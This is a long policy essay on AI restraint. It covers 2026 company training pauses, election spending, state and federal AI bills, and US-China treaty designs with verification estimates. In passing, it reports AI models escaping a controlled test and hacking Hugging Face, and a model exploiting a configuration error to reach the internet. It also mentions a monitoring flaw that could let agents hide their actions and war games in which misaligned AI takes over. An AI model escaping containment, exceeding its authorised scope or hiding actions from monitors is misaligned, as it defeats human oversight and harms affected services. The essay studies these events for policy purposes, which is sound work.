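OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, though no law required it to. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet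 access, then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

The second pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they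 found. Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, dropped a promise to pause whenever the company's safeguards fell short. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. But in a post on 31 August 2026, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, in response to a specific problem, had paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

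The OpenAI pauses also had a specific cause. OpenAI attributed the first to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI reported that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company in a fierce race will evidently accept such burdens for a few weeks when it can identify a fault and see how to fix it.

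This is much weaker evidence that companies would accept a long halt to work on a problem nobody knows how to solve. If safety research removes 15% of the remaining risk each year, 11 days of it lowers a 20% risk by about 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

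### What the election money bought

Campaigners have put most of their visible money into elections. Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. Public First's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

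Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided at the time. These win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. The Intercept found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

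The contest that attracted the most attention was a June primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost it after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The victory may have cost Leading the Future three times as much in lost donations as it spent against Bores. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million, and in October its only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

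A Republican who lost a Montana primary told the Los Angeles Times, in *'I got crushed'* (2026), that he couldn't compete with the $877,000 in advertising a Leading the Future committee had bought for his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, and advertising on that scale is unlikely to have created that margin alone.

Candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. It also supported Obernolte in his primary (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026), and he later introduced the FRONTIER Act. A donor who counts every candidate that Leading the Future helped as a vote against restraint will overstate the opposition.

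The bigger change in November, which had little to do with either network, was that Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill needs 218 votes in a full House, so if the Democrats vote together they have about 40 to spare, and ten additional friendly members will rarely decide the result. Those members may matter more for the bills they write. One of them, Wiener, has already drafted two frontier AI bills and has said he wants federal standards with independent verification.

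Public opinion probably did more than the advertising. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But that question combined worries about advanced AI with worries about electricity bills and local building, and HR NEWS noted just before the election that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. The polls are good evidence that politicians can support more safeguards without fearing a backlash from voters, but they don't show that voters would back a halt to training or still care about AI in two years.

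### The fight over state law

A good deal of effort has gone into protecting existing state AI laws from pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. AI companies have wanted pre-emption for years because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

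The pressure had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But Congress has not passed a pre-emption law, and the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, has moved away from pre-emption. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would still apply.

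This defensive success has modest value for restraint. The frontier laws it protects require disclosure and don't give anyone the power to stop a training run. But it keeps open the chance that a large state will pass a stronger law. At a panel reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected even to a three-year limit on state action, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

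### Campaigns and incidents

The timing of events suggests that campaigning, helped by smaller scares, was enough to produce disclosure laws and a serious federal proposal for more of them. California, New York and Illinois had all acted on frontier AI before the Hugging Face breach. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft containing audits, incident reports and fines on 4 June, about five weeks before the breach.

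The breach changed what legislators were willing to ask for. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the act, wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. Two other members cited the breach when they announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links much of the summer's activity to the breach, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who issued a public warning, and Amodei's essay of 12 September calling for slower development.

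It didn't speed Congress up much. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that legislators couldn't rush AI laws, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. By 17 September, 11 other bills from the same bipartisan package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor, and the FRONTIER Act hadn't had a hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

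The immediate cause of each company pause and of the June export controls was a technical failure or a worrying test result, not a campaign's demand. But campaigners may still deserve some credit. An incident creates an opportunity to act for a few weeks, and people can use it if they have a draft ready. OpenAI could say in August that Astra might be "Critical" because it had defined the term years earlier, when people worried about AI risk were pressing companies to set such thresholds. Subramanyam likewise had a bill to amend because others had already written it.

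The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and tell Congress what caused them. If this works, Congress may be better informed when it responds to the next breach. The effort to set up the caucus would then have made a difference, even though people would attribute the resulting law to the breach.

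### The votes a federal law would need

Published forecasts of binding federal law are mostly vague. Carlsmith calls such a law "decently likely" but gives no date. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought Congress could combine the pieces of the package for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the act and considering going ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation in the new Congress but calls its scope and timing uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

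A bill that every Democrat in the new Senate supports would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Four Republican senators seem achievable for a law on audits and incident reports, since both large developers and safety advocates support something similar. Eleven seem unlikely for a law that can stop training, unless there is a further shock or a change of mind by the president, who has already approved severe measures against individual models. A reporting law before 2029 is therefore much more likely than a power to halt training, and a general ban on superintelligence is less likely than either.

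A rough calculation shows what campaigning for the middle option would have to achieve. Suppose misalignment risk is 20%, and a federal law could hold back every leading American developer for 90 days once a dangerous system exists but before its release. At the rate of safety progress Bostrom assumes for that period, 70% a year, the delay would remove about 5 percentage points of risk if no foreign developer caught up meanwhile. If there is a 40% chance that officials would use the power at the right moment, the law would reduce expected risk by about 2 points. To match Project B, the hypothetical safe choice that removes 0.01 points for $10 million, each $10 million of campaigning would have to raise the chance of such a law by half a percentage point.

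At that rate, Public First's $63 million would have needed to raise the chance by a little over 3 percentage points. That is far more than the 0.05 points Kang found for the average energy policy, but well below the 13 points by which lobbying may have lowered the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of passing, from 55% to 42%. The money may have done this much, by frightening politicians or by putting Wiener in Congress, but most of it went to House races, and votes in the House are no longer the main obstacle. The next $10 million would probably do more if spent on winning over Republican senators, or on redrafting the emergency power so that officials could use it before a catastrophe is imminent.

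## How likely is an international agreement, and what could more effort change?

An American law that halted training would not bind developers in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A long slowdown therefore needs both countries and, before long, nearly everybody else to take part. Critics usually object that neither country has any reason to agree.

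### What each government expects of the other

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. So both press on and end up worse off than if both had held back, unless an outside force such as an enforceable contract changes the rewards.

Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each does best to go for the stag if the other will, and for a hare if the other won't.

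He imagines a government that sees a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a choice, suppose that a surviving world is worth 1 to the government if it sets the terms, 0.5 if the rival does, and 0.75 if they share power. Suppose also that each side wins half the time when both rush. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the surviving world gives:

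| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Government rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | average of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

If the government is sure what the rival will do, it should do the same. Compared with rushing, slowing gains it 0.175 if the rival also slows and loses it 0.15 if the rival rushes. When the government is unsure, slowing is therefore the better choice if it thinks the rival is more than about 46% likely to slow (0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.175)).

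The value of changing a government's beliefs therefore varies widely. Raising its estimate from 10% to 30% leaves its best choice unchanged, but raising it from 40% to 50% reverses that choice. Campaigners don't know a government's estimate, so the value of their work depends on how likely that estimate is to be just below the threshold. Each government is also guessing what the other expects. If American officials keep saying that China will inevitably cheat, Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

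The threshold itself can move:

- If the government expects to win 80% of races, its threshold rises to 58%, while the threshold for a rival that expects to win only 20% falls to 26%. The side that is losing should be easier to persuade.
- If inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the government to rejoin the race, slowing while the rival rushes might be worth 0.3 instead of 0.2. The threshold then falls to 22%.
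- If a joint slowdown would still leave more than a one in three risk of extinction, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. A slowdown is easier to agree on if people have a good plan for using the time.
- If both sides would finish their systems and each system could fail independently, the chance of surviving both is only 20% (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing against a rival that rushes is then worth 0.15, and slowing is better in every case. Carlsmith mentions this possibility too.

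The stag hunt is the wrong model when one player doesn't believe in the danger. A government that sees no risk of extinction gets a payoff of 1 if it rushes while its rival slows, but only 0.75 if it slows too. It will rush whatever its rival does. If it also expects to win more than half the time, it prefers an open race to a joint slowdown, so it wouldn't sign even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

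On these values, a mildly concerned government wouldn't choose to slow either. It would have to put the risk from its own rush above 25%, even if slowing together were perfectly safe. That threshold depends on how much the government minds sharing power, and would fall to 10% if it valued a shared world at 0.9. Diplomats can therefore make a deal more likely by making the shared outcome more attractive to each side, as well as by convincing each side of the danger.

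### Two designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for decades, published the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The treaty would come close to a pure halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition, be the first members of its executive council, and use benefits or, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries.

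The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. These limits are strict enough to prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

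To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track every new chip from the factory. They would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against a country that refused, and could disrupt dangerous projects directly if those measures failed.

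This design depends on governments already being convinced. They would have to give up the prospect of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and America would have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that delay makes the technical side harder, because chips spread and algorithms improve.

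AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slower race instead of a halt. It describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a strategy it calls "Plan A". According to the forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a thread*, *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Ryan Greenblatt, whose own Plan A also assumed about ten years of international cooperation. Another co-author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year.

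Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains the design in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid the rapid feedback loop in which AI systems automate AI research. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in many countries would be free to catch up. Once AI reached the level of the best human experts, in the mid-2030s, everyone would stop advancing it and use those systems to work on alignment, for longer than planned if necessary.

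The most discussed part of the plan covers what happens if the agreement collapses. After several years of building data centres, everyone would have far more chips and could race much faster. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the other's new chips. Chips in America might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and vice versa. Alternatively, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.

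Governments would give up less under this design, because they would still get enormous economic growth, but far more has to be in place for it to work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, the equipment for monitoring data centres is still one or two years from ready. The plan also needs countries to host the data centres and an American government willing to show China its best methods. Kokotajlo calls sharing those methods a real concession, but adds that the deal would in return lock in part of America's lead in computing power.

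### The authors' own odds

*AI 2040* puts the chance that something like its plan will happen at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. People who have spent a year writing a plan may overestimate its chances, but they may also understand the obstacles better than most. The wide range suggests that nobody knows the true chance well, so its midpoint is not a reliable estimate.

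Kokotajlo's account of the incentives fits the stag hunt quite well. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control seriously and expect their position to improve with time, so they have little reason to sign. They might change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, or if they conclude that American computing power will keep them behind. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. US officials may come to worry more about losing control, but while their country is ahead they can always tell themselves that things are going well.

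He also thinks that people are bad at predicting what governments will consider. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They then fought as allies, even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The Trump administration opposed licensing AI but later forced a company to withdraw a model.

His group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The players fairly often agree to shut down AI development worldwide, usually after an AI has escaped or gone rogue, and usually too late. In about ten of the games, the two governments had already agreed in principle on something like the plan, and those games went better on average. But in roughly two of those ten, governments cut computing power without monitoring how people used the rest. Safety research had too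 little computing power, a new American administration ended the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over.

These games can't show how likely a real agreement is, since the group designed them and the players know its concerns. They are more useful as a warning about timing. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the agreement in his group's scenario starts in 2029.

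A funder can use figures like these to work out how much a project would need to raise the chance of an agreement. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the present course, so on his view an agreement would lower the risk by at least about 35 percentage points. A $10 million project would then match Project B's 0.01-point reduction if it raised the chance of an agreement by one in 3,500. If someone instead puts the risk at 20% and expects an agreement to last three years and lower it by about 7.4 points, the project would need to raise that chance by one in 740.

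International restraint is also more likely than a voluntary treaty, since it could come about in other ways. Carlsmith discusses a proposal in which countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. He considers it dangerously unstable, because it fails as soon as somebody finds a good defence, but it could develop without a negotiated agreement. One powerful state or alliance could also impose limits on the others, at a greater risk of war.

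### How long inspectors could hold the line

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can stop people from thinking of better algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. If the leading developers pause and a hidden project keeps improving its algorithms, the time it needs to match them is

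years to catch up = ln(1 ÷ hidden project's share of the leader's computing power) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. The research group Epoch AI later gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, slightly beyond the fast end of that interval. The resulting times are very different:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Project with 10% of the computing power | With 1.5% | With 1% |
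|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× (14-month halving) | 3.9 years | 7.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |

Each time inspectors halve the hidden share, they gain one more halving time, or about eight months at the 2024 rate.

Progress during a pause could be slower than any of these rates. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips, and a treaty would leave a hidden project with few chips and fewer colleagues to learn from. If a pause cut a threefold yearly improvement to about 1.7-fold, all the times in the middle row would double. But AI systems that can do research might speed up progress again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending systems for at least a few years, and potentially for decently longer. He thinks algorithmic progress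 could cause a decades-long pause to fail.

Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic. It reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a military project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to start a runaway feedback loop. In the table, such a project would need less than four years at the 2024 rate to match the frontier as it stood when the pause began. To go further, it would have to make new discoveries with very little equipment. The estimate of more than a decade is plausible if the pause starts early and slows research substantially. If governments wait until the leading systems are almost dangerous, a hidden project that matched them would also be close to building a dangerous one.

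Kokotajlo reasonably argues that anyone who expects a hidden project to succeed within two years should be even more frightened of having no agreement. If 1% of the world's computing power were enough for that, the open projects could do it in a few months. Under *AI 2040*, the open projects could also speed up a little to stay ahead of a suspected cheat, which MIRI's halt would not allow, at least not without amending the treaty.

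Critics think *AI 2040* relies too much on data centres. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted states to restrict the spread of such ideas as they restrict nuclear secrets. Another reader replied that the plan does include efforts to slow algorithmic research. One contributor would let algorithms progress and restrict the supply of chips much more tightly, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project accepts that a complete shutdown is a serious proposal and "might even be better" than its own.

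### Approving the next step without giving it away

Carlsmith doubts that a neutral international body could approve new models for rival states as easily as a national regulator could for rival companies. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable system, and the body needs details of the design to judge whether it is safe. Some of the body's staff come from China or might secretly work for it. American officials would assume that the Chinese government would get the design at once and that any hidden Chinese project would use it. Sharing these details could therefore shorten the pause for everyone.

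MIRI's draft mostly avoids this difficulty by approving nothing dangerous until people have solved the safety problems. *AI 2040* instead requires developers to publish their methods. A leak then does no further damage, but a hidden project gets everything the open ones learn. Kokotajlo accepts this risk because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors, and because outside scientists could use the published methods to spot dangerous practices.

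Limiting the secrets to the two governments isn't obviously safer. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese inspectors, working in each other's laboratories, learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then use it in secret. The agreement would hold only if each was frightened enough to refrain without being able to see what the other was doing, which is much harder to achieve than a signed treaty with inspections.

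Carlsmith hopes that AI tools or neutral evaluators could check a safety case without revealing how a system works. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a frontier model. If it isn't, governments must choose between a halt with no provision for further development and an agreement in which the leader gives up its lead, and a national security adviser would be hard to persuade of either.

### What usually happens to treaties

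Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to the environment. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but most others didn't. Outside those two areas, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

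This evidence is discouraging for a declaration that AI should be safe, but less so for the two designs above, which consist largely of enforcement. It measures how treaties perform after states have joined them, so a funder can't use it to estimate how likely a treaty is.

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop, yet states have seldom agreed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to a problem with monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but if they see too much, the state's rivals learn how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

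Carlsmith's problem with safety cases is a version of the same trade-off, and it may be worse for AI because a thief can use a stolen algorithm immediately. Counting chips is more promising. An inspector doesn't need to know how a model works to confirm that a data centre is serving customers rather than training a new model. Equipment that could prove this without revealing anything else would remove much of the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman identify.

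International agreements often end early. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in force for barely two years. These examples are part of the argument for finishing the safety work within a decade or two instead of planning for fifty years of restraint.

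### The position since September 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI directly. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American system accidentally attacked Chinese computers, officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated. Through regular contact, each government may also learn what the other fears. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train, and the announcement doesn't commit either side to negotiate a limit. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News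 reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Companies have moved a little further in public. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed global cooperation as one of three steps for slowing AI. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This may make American restraint seem slightly more credible in Beijing, but no company can make the commitments a treaty would require from its government.

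Both governments probably still put the chance that the other will slow down well below the stag hunt's 46% threshold, and at least one may not yet see enough danger for that threshold to matter. The dialogue is a reason to think that these beliefs can change. An agreement within a year or two still looks unlikely without a severe shock, and the lower half of the range in *AI 2040* seems easier to defend than the upper half.

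### Where more effort could help

Verification is the most concrete option. Engineers could develop devices that show what a data centre is doing, kits for fitting them to existing chips, and audits that protect trade secrets. Kokotajlo's group expects the initial hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later hardware to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that both governments will want an agreement in time, and a 50% chance that they could verify one if they do. The chance of an agreement is then 10%. Work that raises the chance of adequate verification to 60% would add two percentage points. If an agreement would remove 7.4 points of risk, as in the three-year pause above, that work would reduce risk by about 0.15 points in expectation. It would be as cost-effective as Project B even if it cost nearly $150 million.

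Two frightened governments would probably pay to develop the devices themselves, so early work mainly saves the one or two years that development takes. Those years matter little if governments become worried in 2027 about a danger that arrives in 2035, but they could decide the outcome if governments wait for a disaster before acting, as the players in the war games usually did.

Work on tracking chips can start before anyone wants an agreement. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave China unable to account for its own chips, and so unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted to comply. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. If better records halved the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.75%, they would add about eight months to a pause that would otherwise last 3.8 years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 15% a year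 during the pause, the extra months reduce it by about one percentage point. Even with only a 10% chance of an agreement, the expected gain is about ten times Project B's, provided that the agreement lasts long enough to use the extra time.

Unofficial talks let scientists and former officials explore ideas their governments can't yet state. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Such talks cost far less than an election campaign. They change very little when the participants already agree with one another and their governments ignore them, and they are most useful when participants can report back to people in power who are already close to believing that the other side might cooperate.

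Governments that suddenly want an agreement will also need a text. MIRI has drafted treaty articles that diplomats could adapt and a staged path to the full treaty, while *AI 2040* has supplements on verification and hidden projects. Solving a problem that both plans leave open would probably add more than writing a third general plan. Open problems include how to approve a new system without revealing its design and which countries would accept a rival's data centres.

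Public persuasion works best with simple ideas. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi expects that most people who discuss the plan won't read it and will remember only a few points, above all that people should slow AI down and that this requires a deal with China. Those points may be enough to persuade American voters, but they won't reach Chinese leaders, who are more likely to listen to their own scientists. Evidence of dangerous behaviour that Chinese laboratories can reproduce on Chinese models may therefore persuade those leaders more than anything written in Washington.

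On the same invented figures, raising the chance that both governments want an agreement from 20% to 30% would add five percentage points to the overall chance, while the same ten-point increase for verification would add two. But an engineering team can say roughly what it would build with the next $10 million, whereas nobody can estimate as confidently how much it would cost to change two governments' minds, or whether an incident would change them first.

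## Should effort go first to domestic or to international restraint?

A donor with $10 million could spend it on a campaign for an American law or on work towards an agreement between the United States and China. The law is easier to get, because only one government has to act. But Carlsmith warns that domestic restraint "will only go so far" if other countries are less restrained. How far it can go depends on the size of the country's lead over the others.

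Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans stop, the Chinese catch up in seven months. If the Americans go at half speed, they stay ahead for 14 months but make seven months' worth of normal progress in that time, so they still gain only seven months for safety work. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei's version of this limit, which is that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

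### How far ahead is the United States?

Published estimates vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Epoch AI uses an index of general capability. Since 2023, in data that run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
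- DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the same model three to six months behind, as Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports.
- The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate covers cyber tasks only, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents it as a general one.
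- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published in December 2026, gives six and a half months across dozens of tests.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3%, which doesn't convert into a number of months.

Seven months is a sensible working estimate of America's lead over China in general AI ability. The lead may have been shorter in early 2026. Epoch AI found then that the best open-weight models from any country were only four months behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies release most of their best models as open weights. But these comparisons mostly use public release dates, and American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead.

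ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, because they learn so much from American models. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies. The think tank IFP estimates that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change.

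Cutting the computing power that American companies use for research would set them back further. If a sixteenfold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each halving of American research computing would set them back a little over three months. They could stay ahead after one halving. A tenfold cut would set them back about 11 months, which is more than their whole lead, even with ChinaTalk's two extra months. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could regulate alone and probably stay ahead seems right for moderate limits but doubtful for severe ones.

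A country acting alone therefore has perhaps seven months to a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. On present estimates, domestic restraint would provide only part of that.

### The same money at home or abroad

A seven-month delay could still reduce risk substantially. Suppose, as in the earlier federal law example, that misalignment risk is 20% and there is a 40% chance that officials would use the law at the right moment. At the rates of safety progress Bostrom assumes once a dangerous system exists, seven months of delay would remove about 7 percentage points of risk. The law would then reduce risk by just under 3 points on average.

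Suppose $10 million would raise either the chance of such a law by 0.5 percentage points or the chance of an international agreement by 0.02 percentage points. Suppose also that the agreement would reduce risk by 35 percentage points, as it would on Daniel Kokotajlo's view of the danger.

| Use of $10 million | Added chance of success | Risk removed by success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 0.5 pp | 3 pp | 0.015 pp |
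| Domestic law that also helps an agreement | 0.5 pp | 3.7 pp | 0.0185 pp |
| International agreement | 0.02 pp | 35 pp | 0.007 pp |
| International agreement, if the money does more | 0.06 pp | 35 pp | 0.021 pp |

Before counting any effect the law would have on the chance of an agreement, the domestic campaign is about twice as good as spending the money abroad. Its advantage grows if having the law would raise that chance by two points. The law would then reduce risk by another 0.7 points (2% × 35), which adds 0.0035 points to the campaign's expected gain. But if spending the money abroad raised the chance of an agreement by 0.06 points, it would be the better choice even after including this extra gain.

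With the link included, domestic effort has the higher expected value if the same money would raise the law's chance by at least 9.5 times as much as it would raise the agreement's (35 ÷ 3.7). All the changes in probability here are invented, and nobody has the evidence to distinguish 0.02 from 0.06. It is easier to judge whether a national law is ten times as easy to influence as a treaty between rivals, and many people would say it is.

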